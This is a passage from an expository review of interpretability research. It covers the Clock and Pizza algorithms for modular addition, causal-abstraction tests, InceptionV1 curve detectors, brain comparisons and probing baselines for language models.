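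This circular structure is not universal in networks trained on modular addition, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers met a strict criterion for circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of the deeper ones did. Where the circle appears, it matches the task's known structure.

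### Clock: adding the angles

The first algorithm comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Later writers call it Clock. For 10 + 3 modulo 12, it works as follows:

1. Place 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°.
2. Add the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°. The network has only the coordinates, so it has to multiply them: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), with a similar formula for the sine.
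3. Score each answer by how close it is to that angle, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

One circle is not enough when the modulus is large. Nanda and colleagues used *p* = 113, for which a single circle would give the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours on the circle 0.998. Their network added the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, while an answer one too high or too low scores about −2.

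The evidence for this algorithm was unusually thorough. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. In the perceptron's output, the researchers found directions for the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*) at each frequency, and the formulas explained 93–98% of the variance along those directions. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

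These results show that the network uses the circles and arrives at the angle of the sum, but they give less evidence of how it computes that angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, point out that Nanda and colleagues described the perceptron's inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other.

### Pizza: averaging the points

Zhong and colleagues found a way to reach the same answers without multiplying anything. Their Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which is usually inside the circle:

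midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

For 7 + 6, the points are at 210° and 180°, so their midpoint is at 195°, 0.97 of the radius from the centre. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is at 15°, 0.26 of the radius from the centre. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. Each answer has its own line, and the area nearest to that line forms two opposite slices of the pizza.

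The network still has to treat the two ends of a line alike, which it can do by doubling the angle. Twice 15° is 30°, the position of 1, and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same position. Doubling an angle is easier for a network than adding two, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly equal to cos 2*t*, and two ReLU units can make an absolute value. In a network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed weight by weight, 44 units closely approximated the doubled angle for one circle.

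Pizza's score for an answer is Clock's multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 7 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Both algorithms start from the same circle and output 1 for both sums, so we need their scores to distinguish them. Clock's confidence is the same for the two sums, but Pizza's is much lower for 10 + 3 because the numbers are nearly opposite each other. For 7 + 1, the numbers are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is at the centre and Pizza gives every answer a score of zero.

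### What separates the two in trained networks

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. They fixed the attention weights in Model A, so its attention could only add the two embeddings. Model B was an ordinary transformer, whose attention can also multiply because the weights it applies to one number can depend on the other.

They then kept one circle at a time in Model A's embeddings and removed the rest. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Because the two formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would still explain about 80% of the variance if a network ran Pizza perfectly on a single circle. The observed 75% is therefore roughly what one would expect from a network that runs only Pizza.

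The second measure, gradient symmetry, is how similarly small changes to the two embeddings affect a score. The effects should match under Pizza, because only the midpoint matters, while under Clock the effect of changing one embedding generally depends on the other. Symmetry was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B. But Model A's fixed attention adds the embeddings before the perceptron receives them, so its design nearly guarantees a high value. The result therefore rules out Clock for Model A but is only weak evidence for Pizza.

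The errors are better evidence because the Pizza formula predicts which sums should fail. With only its first circle kept, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. Model B's accuracy with one circle didn't depend on *a* − *b*. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%.

A network can learn Pizza without fixed attention. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained a wide transformer with ordinary attention that did so. Its gradient symmetry was 99.5%, and its scores depended strongly on *a* − *b*. They also trained networks with partly fixed attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms, though some networks may combine them.

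### When a Pizza network looks like Clock

The scores separate neatly only when a circle is isolated. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete output of a fixed-attention network they had trained, the Clock formula fit better, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86 for Pizza.

They traced this to a weaker signal in the perceptron. Most units respond mainly to one frequency and slightly to twice that frequency, and the weaker response adds a term proportional to

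−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This term is positive when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where Pizza is weak, and negative when they are close together. If its weight is 0.4 in the clock example, the score for the correct answer becomes 0.26 + 0.35 = 0.61 for 10 + 3, and 0.97 − 0.35 = 0.62 for 7 + 6. The scores are almost equal, as they would be under Clock, although the network has only averaged points and taken absolute values.

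Yip and colleagues confirmed that Pizza was still at work by separating out the part of the output that comes from absolute values. For this part, the *R*² was 0.99 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock. They also explained how the perceptron doubles the angle. Each unit has an angle at which it responds most strongly, and it pushes the output towards twice that angle. Adding up hundreds of units with evenly spread angles approximates an integral, much as adding up thin rectangles gives the area under a curve:

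∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The real network differed from the exact integral by 3–5%. From the weights alone, without trying every sum, Yip and colleagues could bound this error at 48–70%, depending on the frequency. The bound is loose, but it covers every input. They trained 150 more networks to check how general the explanation was. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires.

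A good fit between the Clock formula and a network's output is therefore weak evidence that the network multiplies. This limitation applies to part of the original case for Clock and to work that uses the same methods. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images. Finding the angle of the sum inside a model doesn't show whether it multiplied coordinates or doubled the angle of a midpoint.

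### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject the distinction altogether in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They downloaded the two kinds of network that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the input to the perceptron, grouping units by frequency.

The two algorithms should arrange pairs of numbers in different shapes. If attention has already added the angles, each pair should lie on a circle at the angle of its sum. If attention has only averaged the embeddings, the pairs should fill a disc. Both networks showed a disc. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the units were most active when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, the units needed four dimensions and the pairs formed a torus, the surface of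 a ring doughnut.

They also derived this result mathematically. Suppose each unit receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*,

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*).

The units together form the disc when the two shifts *φ* and *ψ* are always equal, and the torus when the shifts are independent. Neither case can produce the circle that Clock requires. Across hundreds of trained networks covering both of Zhong's designs, the shifts were usually close to equal in each design. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both designs run the same algorithm and that Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't occur naturally.

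The disc is good evidence against a pure Clock in these networks, but their other results don't support the stronger conclusion. They recalculated Zhong's two measures and compared the designs on a scale where larger values mean a greater difference. The designs differed by 0.78 in gradient symmetry, which they label a very strong difference, and by 0.21 in how the scores depend on *a* − *b*. The ranges overlap, so neither measure can always identify a network's design, but the averages are far from equal. They also report that a few units in the networks with ordinary attention respond to the angle of the sum itself. Averaging the embeddings can't produce that response, so attention must do some multiplying, which they describe as a weak nonlinearity.

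A mixed account would fit all of this. Networks with ordinary attention may mostly average the embeddings, with a small amount of multiplication that helps when the numbers are nearly opposite. Researchers could test this by fixing the attention weights of a trained Model B at their average values, so that attention can no longer multiply. The network should do about as well as before if multiplication is unimportant, but if it relies on multiplication, scores should fall most for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

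### Two algorithms or two versions of one

Several of the same researchers had already proposed a different way to unify the field in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). They accept that networks may use different circuits but regard these as versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number modulo 12 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

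A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split in this way, but a network can do something similar with circles. Suppose one unit is active when the answer is 0, 1 or 2, which are neighbours on a 12-hour clock face. Another is active when the answer is 8, 1 or 6, which are neighbours on the circle with frequency 5. If both are active, the answer must be 1. McCracken and colleagues call such groups of neighbours approximate cosets.

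They tested the idea on networks with one to four layers and a wide range of training settings. Replacing the units with simple fitted waves usually left a network's accuracy intact, although the deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. As predicted, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus. Frequencies that divide 66 appeared disproportionately often in networks trained modulo 66. For these frequencies, the groups correspond to exact remainders.

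None of this shows whether a network uses Clock or Pizza, and McCracken and colleagues don't claim that it does. They compare the two to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. Their prediction about the number of frequencies assumes only that the scores are sums of cosines, which Nanda and colleagues had found. The account is therefore right about something the networks have in common, but it leaves out the step Zhong and colleagues were arguing about.

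| Description of the algorithm | Does it cover both Clock and Pizza? | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Return the sum modulo *p* | Yes | The answers |
| Narrow down the answer on several circles and combine the results | Yes | How many frequencies a network learns |
| Multiply coordinates to add angles | Only Clock | Equal confidence for near and opposite numbers |
| Average the points and double the angle | Only Pizza | Which sums fail when a circle is removed |

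The dispute is partly about facts and partly about terminology. Experiments have answered some of the factual questions about what the perceptron receives, how much attention multiplies and how the scores depend on *a* − *b*. Once those questions are settled, whether to count one algorithm or two depends on the purpose of the description. Someone who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs the more detailed description.

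Researchers can also miss an algorithm because of how they describe the data. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had found no small set of frequencies, which suggested that the network used a less interpretable method. Those analyses had arranged the numbers in the order that suits addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead ordered them as successive powers of a single number, and a few clear frequencies appeared. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. In this order, multiplying numbers means adding their places in the list: 2 is second and 6 is third, so their product is the fifth number, 5. When a network seems to match a domain's structure poorly, researchers may therefore have compared it with the wrong part of that structure.

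### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

Comparing scores works for modular addition because both candidate algorithms have formulas. *Causal abstraction* is a more general method. Researchers write down an algorithm with its intermediate variables, match each variable to part of the network's activations, and check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the matching activations.

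The usual test is the interchange intervention, the form of patching described earlier. Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 12, and the proposed algorithm first adds the first two. For 10 + 3 + 2, this intermediate sum is 1 and the answer is 3. For 7 + 8 + 5, the intermediate sum is 3. Replacing the 1 in the first calculation with the 3 from the second gives 3 + 2 = 5. Researchers copy the activations proposed to hold the intermediate sum from the second run into the first and check whether the network also answers 5. Under a rival algorithm that first adds the last two numbers, the same swap would give 10 + 1 = 11.

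Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Even a perfect score might not separate Clock from Pizza. Suppose researchers copy the activations for the combined numbers from 10 + 3 into 7 + 6. Nothing changes under Clock, while the score for 1 falls from 0.97 to 0.26 under Pizza. But 1 is still the highest-scoring answer, so a test that records only answers would count the swap as a success for both.

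### Several explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A program can compute XOR in several ways. It might check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it might check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is. The intermediate variables differ, so these would be different explanations of the network.

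Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. In one, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour and then interpret that part. Many parts reproduced XOR perfectly, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations. In the other, researchers start with an algorithm and search for it in the activations. More than one algorithm reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in the same network, and the same algorithm fitted in several places.

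XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few swaps on which an explanation could fail. A network that adds modulo 59 has 3,481 inputs, so a false explanation has many more chances to fail. But the network also has far more units in which to find a false explanation, and nobody could try all the candidates. The result shows that passing these tests doesn't prove an explanation is the only one, which is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network contains a unique explanation for researchers to extract. It doesn't show that large networks always have several equally good explanations.

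*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) identifies a further weakness, in the step that matches variables to activations. Most studies use a linear map, which assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions. If any map is allowed, almost any algorithm can be fitted to almost any network, so the test becomes uninformative. A sufficiently flexible map can itself compute the variable and then set the activations to produce the required output. The paper reports an interchange accuracy of over 80% with nonlinear maps on untrained networks with random weights.

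As with powerful probes, researchers can compare the result with the same test on an untrained network. They can also allow only linear maps, but then they may reject a correct algorithm because the network stores its variables in some other way, as the Othello network does with black and white discs. The dilemma in the paper's title is that unrestricted maps prove nothing, while restricting them requires an assumption about how the network stores its variables.

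Méloux and colleagues write that researchers could give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predict what the network does or help people control it. Two explanations that agree about every intervention of interest would then be equally good. Researchers who want a single explanation, perhaps to understand the network as well as control it, would need stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence.

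The useful evidence for telling Clock from Pizza came from testing predictions on which the two algorithms differ, such as whether accuracy drops for opposite numbers. Such a test can eliminate one of the named candidates, but it can't rule out an algorithm that nobody has thought of yet. The mixture of averaging and weak multiplication, for example, was not one of the original two candidates.

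## Rebuilding a vision circuit from its weights

Nobody has a formula for recognising a dog in a photograph, so researchers studying image classifiers can't compare two known algorithms as they did with Clock and Pizza. They have mostly matched single units to visual concepts. In one unusually detailed project, they also worked out from the weights how a small group of units detects curves, and built a copy of it by hand.

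Most of the networks in this work are convolutional. A convolutional unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, and its activations form a map with high values wherever the pattern it detects occurs.

### Matching units to labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with 1,197 visual concepts, such as lamps, legs and colours. They used images with labels for most of these concepts at the level of single pixels, and scored each unit as follows:

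1. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the images.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above that level.
3. Compare this region with the labelled region for a concept, adding up the pixels over many images:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region).

4. Call the unit a detector for the concept if the IoU, short for intersection over union, is above 0.04.

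*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that 0.04 is a surprisingly low threshold and that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Two regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. But the first step also keeps scores low, because the unit's region covers only about 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a unit whose region lies entirely inside the concept's would score at most about 0.10. Two regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025 by chance. A score of 0.04 is therefore good evidence of a correlation, but it doesn't justify calling a unit a "lamp detector" without further investigation. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

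Human raters also judged the labels. In the fifth layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because the image collection had few labels for simple textures and shapes.

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are special. They replaced the 256 units of the fifth layer with 256 random perpendicular directions, which rotates the activations without losing information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so concepts line up with units far better than with arbitrary directions. However, a network that undid the rotation in the next layer would give exactly the same answers, so a network could classify equally well without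 interpretable units.

### Selective units and important units

The rotation doesn't show whether a trained network relies on its interpretable units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, examined a related property, *class selectivity*, which is high when a unit responds much more strongly to one class of images than to the others. They measured importance by removing units and recording how much accuracy fell. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

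As with attention heads, other units may compensate when researchers remove only one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study that confirmed the result for single units but, when removing several together, found signs that selectivity helps. In another study, removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units in order to learn. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective, a method that Meta AI (2020) explains for a general audience. In simplified form,

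loss = classification error − *α* × (average selectivity),

so a positive *α* encourages selectivity and a negative *α* discourages it. Networks trained against selectivity still learned to classify, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that networks don't need class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this with evidence that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

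Some interpretable units do affect what a network does. Hu and colleagues cite two later studies by Bau's group, from 2018 and 2020, in which changing units with a recognisable meaning changed the network's behaviour. The 2018 study examined networks that generate images.

These findings are compatible because a unit can match a concept without being selective for a class. A lamp detector might help a network recognise bedrooms, offices and hotel lobbies. Its class selectivity would be low, but removing it could still hurt the network's performance. The same is true of a unit that detects curves, since almost every kind of object has curves.

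### Ten units that respond to curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Each unit seemed to respond to curves facing a particular way, although nobody had trained the network to detect curves.

The researchers first examined how one of these units, number 379, responds to photographs. It is active in only 11% of cases. Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and patches without a curve. When the unit was strongly active, the patch nearly always contained a suitable curve. But strong activations are very rare, and most of the patches he labelled as curves came from the many cases with weak or no activation. The researchers attributed this partly to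 labelling errors. They didn't report precision and recall, because a few mistakes among so many inactive cases would have dominated the result.

They instead weighted each case by activation strength. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. Some of the remaining 45% came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but he found these by examining what had activated the unit, so this part of the comparison was not blind.

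Drawings gave the researchers a better ground truth, because they drew each curve themselves and knew its orientation and radius exactly. Some simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Each of the ten units responded most at one orientation and less as the curve turned away from it, and where one unit stopped responding, another started. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

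The researchers also tested whether the units respond to anything with the right orientation. They drew angles, which activated the units when one side lined up with the preferred curve. The response grew as they rounded the corner into an arc, so the units do prefer curves. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

These experiments intervene on the image rather than on the network. They show what activates the units, but not how the network computes that response or what later layers do with it.

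### Reading the algorithm from the weights

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the computation back to the pixels. The first layers detect edges at various angles. Later layers combine edges into short lines, then short lines into longer lines and early curves, and finally longer lines and early curves into the curves of layer 3b. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter explains that a unit has positive weights from earlier-layer units that detect simpler shapes along the tangent of its own shape.

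For example, a simplified unit that detects an arch checks for short lines in three places. On the left, it adds 1 for a rising line and subtracts 1 for a falling one. In the middle, it adds 1 for a flat line. On the right, it adds 1 for a falling line and subtracts 1 for a rising one. It then subtracts 1 from the total and applies a ReLU.

| Shape | Lines on the left, in the middle and on the right | Result | Output |
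|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | Rising, flat, falling | 2 | 2 |
| Pointed roof | Rising, none, falling | 1 | 1 |
| Straight horizontal line | Flat, flat, flat | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | Falling, flat, rising | −2 | 0 |

The real unit's responses follow the same order. Before the ReLU, its values were highest for curves like the one it detects, lower for angles, close to zero for straight lines and most negative for curves facing the opposite way. The weights therefore explain the unit's weaker and negative responses as well as its strongest one. However, the researchers studied the responses and the weights in the same project, so this agreement doesn't confirm a prediction made in advance.

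The ten units also have nearly the same circuit, rotated to ten different angles. Shah estimates that symmetries like this reduce the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50. Without them, fully explaining the weights might have been infeasible.

### Building the detectors by hand

Chris Olah, one of the researchers, then built curve detectors in an empty network by setting the weights by hand. According to Shah, he did so without looking at InceptionV1's weights, and the result has around 50,000 weights. The researchers showed the same drawings to both networks. The handmade units responded much as InceptionV1's learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to colour and texture.

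*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes the resemblance to show that the researchers had correctly described how the curve circuit is organised. The rebuilding alone shows only that the described steps are enough to produce the responses, since many curve-detecting programs work quite differently from InceptionV1. The evidence that InceptionV1 takes these steps comes from its weights. But a diagram of the weights could leave out something essential, and rebuilding helps reveal the omission because the handmade network would then fail to detect curves.

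To set weights by hand, a researcher has to commit to every step of the computation, and a wrong step is likely to show in the network's responses. A match between a representation and domain ground truth doesn't require that commitment or expose wrong steps. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both represent numbers on a circle but add them differently, so finding the circle doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

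The handmade version is weak on colour and texture. InceptionV1's own units cope with both, so the network must contain some machinery that the handmade version lacks. Olah reproduced the part of the algorithm that deals with clean shapes.

Similar responses to drawings also don't show how well the handmade units could do the original units' job inside the network. To measure that, researchers have to silence the natural units, pass the handmade units' outputs to the later layers and calculate

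recovery = (accuracy with handmade units − accuracy with units silenced) / (original accuracy − accuracy with units silenced).

For example, if silencing the units reduced accuracy from 70% to 68% and the handmade units brought it back to 69%, the recovery would be 50%. A high recovery would mean that the later layers get most of what they need from the handmade units, but it wouldn't explain how those layers use curves to recognise a dog or a clock.

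### What a circuit leaves out

Later work has tested how much of a network's behaviour a circuit preserves. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examines what justifies the choice of connections in another InceptionV1 diagram, in which a car unit combines windows, wheels and car bodies. It proposes removing connections automatically while measuring how much of the unit's response remains. Andrade (2025) used pruning to extract a separate circuit for each category in an image classifier. After an adjustment to each circuit's overall activation level, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy on new images, compared with 52.3% for the full network.

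*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a much worse result for circuits made of features. With everything outside the circuit removed, the real circuit did no better than a random one of the same size. Restoring the most active 3–4% of the other features brought back nearly all of the original effect, whereas a random circuit never recovered, however many other features the researchers restored. The circuit was therefore important but far from sufficient, and a diagram showing only the circuit would have been correct about its parts without explaining the output.

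The ten curve units may not be the right parts either. They leave gaps in the orientations they cover, and Cammarata and colleagues found other units, each responding to two orientations, that help fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) propose that all the curve units read from one continuous structure in the activations, where each position represents a different curve.

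Fel and colleagues grouped the directions of a dictionary into small blocks, so that a feature could have several dimensions. They first tested the method on artificial data with known structures such as circles and spheres. The blocks captured 93–97% of the variance of each structure, while a standard sparse autoencoder captured about 53% because it split the structures into pieces. If they are right about InceptionV1, the number of curve detectors depends partly on how finely a method divides a continuous range. Olah's account of how lines form curves could still hold, since it doesn't require exactly ten units.

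The account has some support from a different kind of network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced how a transformer forms a feature for the upper half of a curve. Line features combined into a simple curve feature, which then combined with other line features into a more complex one, much as in InceptionV1.

### Images made to activate a unit

Cammarata and colleagues rely on *feature visualisation*, which starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make a chosen unit as active as possible. For the curve units this always produced curves, even when the procedure also favoured varied images. They treat this as part of their evidence that the units are activated by curves themselves rather than by something that merely accompanies curves. They also used such images to label the earlier units in the circuit.

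Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualisations can be made to show almost anything. They gave a network a "fooling circuit" that turned a unit's visualisation into an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa, without changing the network's accuracy on photographs. This works because the images generated while optimising a visualisation look nothing like photographs, so a unit can respond differently to the two.

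Adding fooling circuits requires access to the network, and nobody had tampered with InceptionV1, so the result is most worrying for someone auditing a model that its developer might want to disguise. But it also shows that a visualisation alone can't establish what a unit does with ordinary images, even in a network nobody has tampered with. The case for the curve units is safer than most because the drawings, the hand-labelled photographs and the rebuilt network don't depend on visualisation in the same way.

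### The brain as ground truth

Vision also offers a kind of ground truth that arithmetic and board games lack, because animals do the same task. Edge detectors like those in InceptionV1's first layers exist in the primary visual cortex. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animals before anyone found them in this network. Cammarata and colleagues describe a more specific resemblance, which they call weak evidence. Their curve units respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve. When another group searched for the image that most excited a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the best was a circle with lines sticking out of it.

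If a network's edge detectors resemble those of the visual cortex, that is little evidence that the rest of its computation does too. Fel and colleagues recall that in 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an algorithm only to describe natural images with few active elements. It learned filters like those of the visual cortex without classifying anything. Edge detectors may therefore be a good way for almost any system to encode natural images, whatever it does with them next.

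Units without a known counterpart in the brain can still be real. InceptionV1 has 15 units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which the researchers hadn't expected.

Some researchers go beyond single resemblances and score whole networks by how well they predict neural responses. They show the same images to an animal and a network, train a linear probe to predict each neuron's response from the network's activations, and test the probe on new images. Like any probe result, a high score must be compared with the scores from untrained networks and simple image properties, and it is open to the same objections as decoding from brain activity.

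Others compare which pairs of images each system treats as similar, the measure that gave misleading results in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. Dujmović and colleagues showed that systems that work differently can have highly similar representations. Suppose one system responds only to shape and another only to colour, and every test image is a red circle or a blue square. Both systems will group the circles together and the squares together, so their similarities agree perfectly. A red square would reveal the difference, because the first system would group it with the other squares and the second with the circles.

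Supporters of brain benchmarks can reply that a single experiment was never meant to settle the matter. In 2020, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues argued for integrative benchmarking, which means evaluating a network on many experiments together. The red square would then be one more test, and if a network passes hundreds of varied tests, its score is less likely to come from a coincidence in one set of images. This answers the toy example well, but it helps less when every experiment uses natural photographs, in which shape, colour and texture tend to go together.

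Comparing interventions on brains and networks would be more informative than adding predictions. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which damaging, silencing or stimulating face-selective neurons changed how animals or people perceived faces. Researchers could silence a network's face-selective units and check whether it makes the same mistakes as those subjects. It may not, since a 2026 preprint by Alish Dipani and Apurva Ratan Murty, which Hu and colleagues also cite, reports that category selectivity in the human brain is distinct from that in artificial networks.

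## What external ground truth language models have

Vision researchers can check a network against photographs, drawings and brain recordings. Researchers who study language models seem to have less external evidence. A researcher who labels a feature "flattery" has usually read the passages on which it is most active and decided what they have in common. Another reader might call the same feature "politeness", and there is no reference database like Swiss-Prot to settle which label is right. Findings of this kind can be checked only against the interpreter's own reading.

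Many findings can be checked against an external ground truth, because a lot of text is about things that have a right answer. Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature that is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in the text face ":)" and on lines of code that draw an eye. Anyone can run the code and see whether an eye appears. They also note that having a concept requires a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly, and that this difference must depend on something other than what seems right to whoever applies it. For the drawing code, the picture on the screen provides that independent standard.

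### Which variables people can check

| Variable | What settles the right answer | Room for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of two numbers, the day after Monday, the characters so far in a line, the value of a variable in a program | A calculation | None |
| The location of a city, the date of a film | Measurements and records | Very little |
| A word's part of speech, the boundaries of a phrase | Linguists who follow a written scheme | Some, because another scheme may divide language differently |
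| A model's goals, its beliefs, its intent to deceive | Nothing that researchers agree on | A great deal |

The variables in the first row provide ground truth as good as the Othello board. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the bracketed sum equals 9 and the whole expression equals 27, so researchers can look for both values. Some of these variables also have a known shape, as modular addition does. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) cites a finding that language models represent the days of the week on a circle.

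Grammatical labels are a less certain ground truth. Linguists have to decide whether "Spanish" in "Spanish teacher" is a noun or an adjective, so a probe that matches their labels has matched their scheme. The labels are still useful, since different people can apply them consistently and they were chosen independently of the network.

### What the spelling of a name gives away

A variable that people can check perfectly may still be a poor test of a model if the text reveals it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg applies floors and headroom to several well-known probing studies of language models. In the first, Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from Meta's Llama-2 when the model received only a name or a headline.

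Garg's baseline uses no language model. It counts every string of two to four characters in the name and learns to predict the location or date from those counts. A place whose name ends in "-grad" is probably in eastern Europe, and some names in the study included a state, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". The scores are *R*² values for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

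| Names | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Works of entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
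| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling accounts for much of the score for places around the world, but the probes recover most of the rest. Llama-2 must have learned something from its training text about where these places are.

For New York, by contrast, the smaller model's probe does worse than the floor, and the larger model's is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which may be all that the probes picked up. The original study found that probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of their training data. Its suggestion that larger models may form a map of the city is hard to support from these scores, because a larger model could simply be better at using the clues in the names.

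The shares are approximate. Locating a city from its name takes knowledge that isn't in the probe's training data, so Garg can't estimate the best possible score and sets the ceiling at 1 instead, which makes the shares too small. A better way of reading the spelling would raise the floor and reduce them further. None of the comparisons shows whether Llama-2 uses the coordinates when it generates text.

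### Truth on a new topic

In the second study, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that language models represent whether a statement is true. They used a probe to find a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones, and the same direction often separated true from false statements about a different topic.

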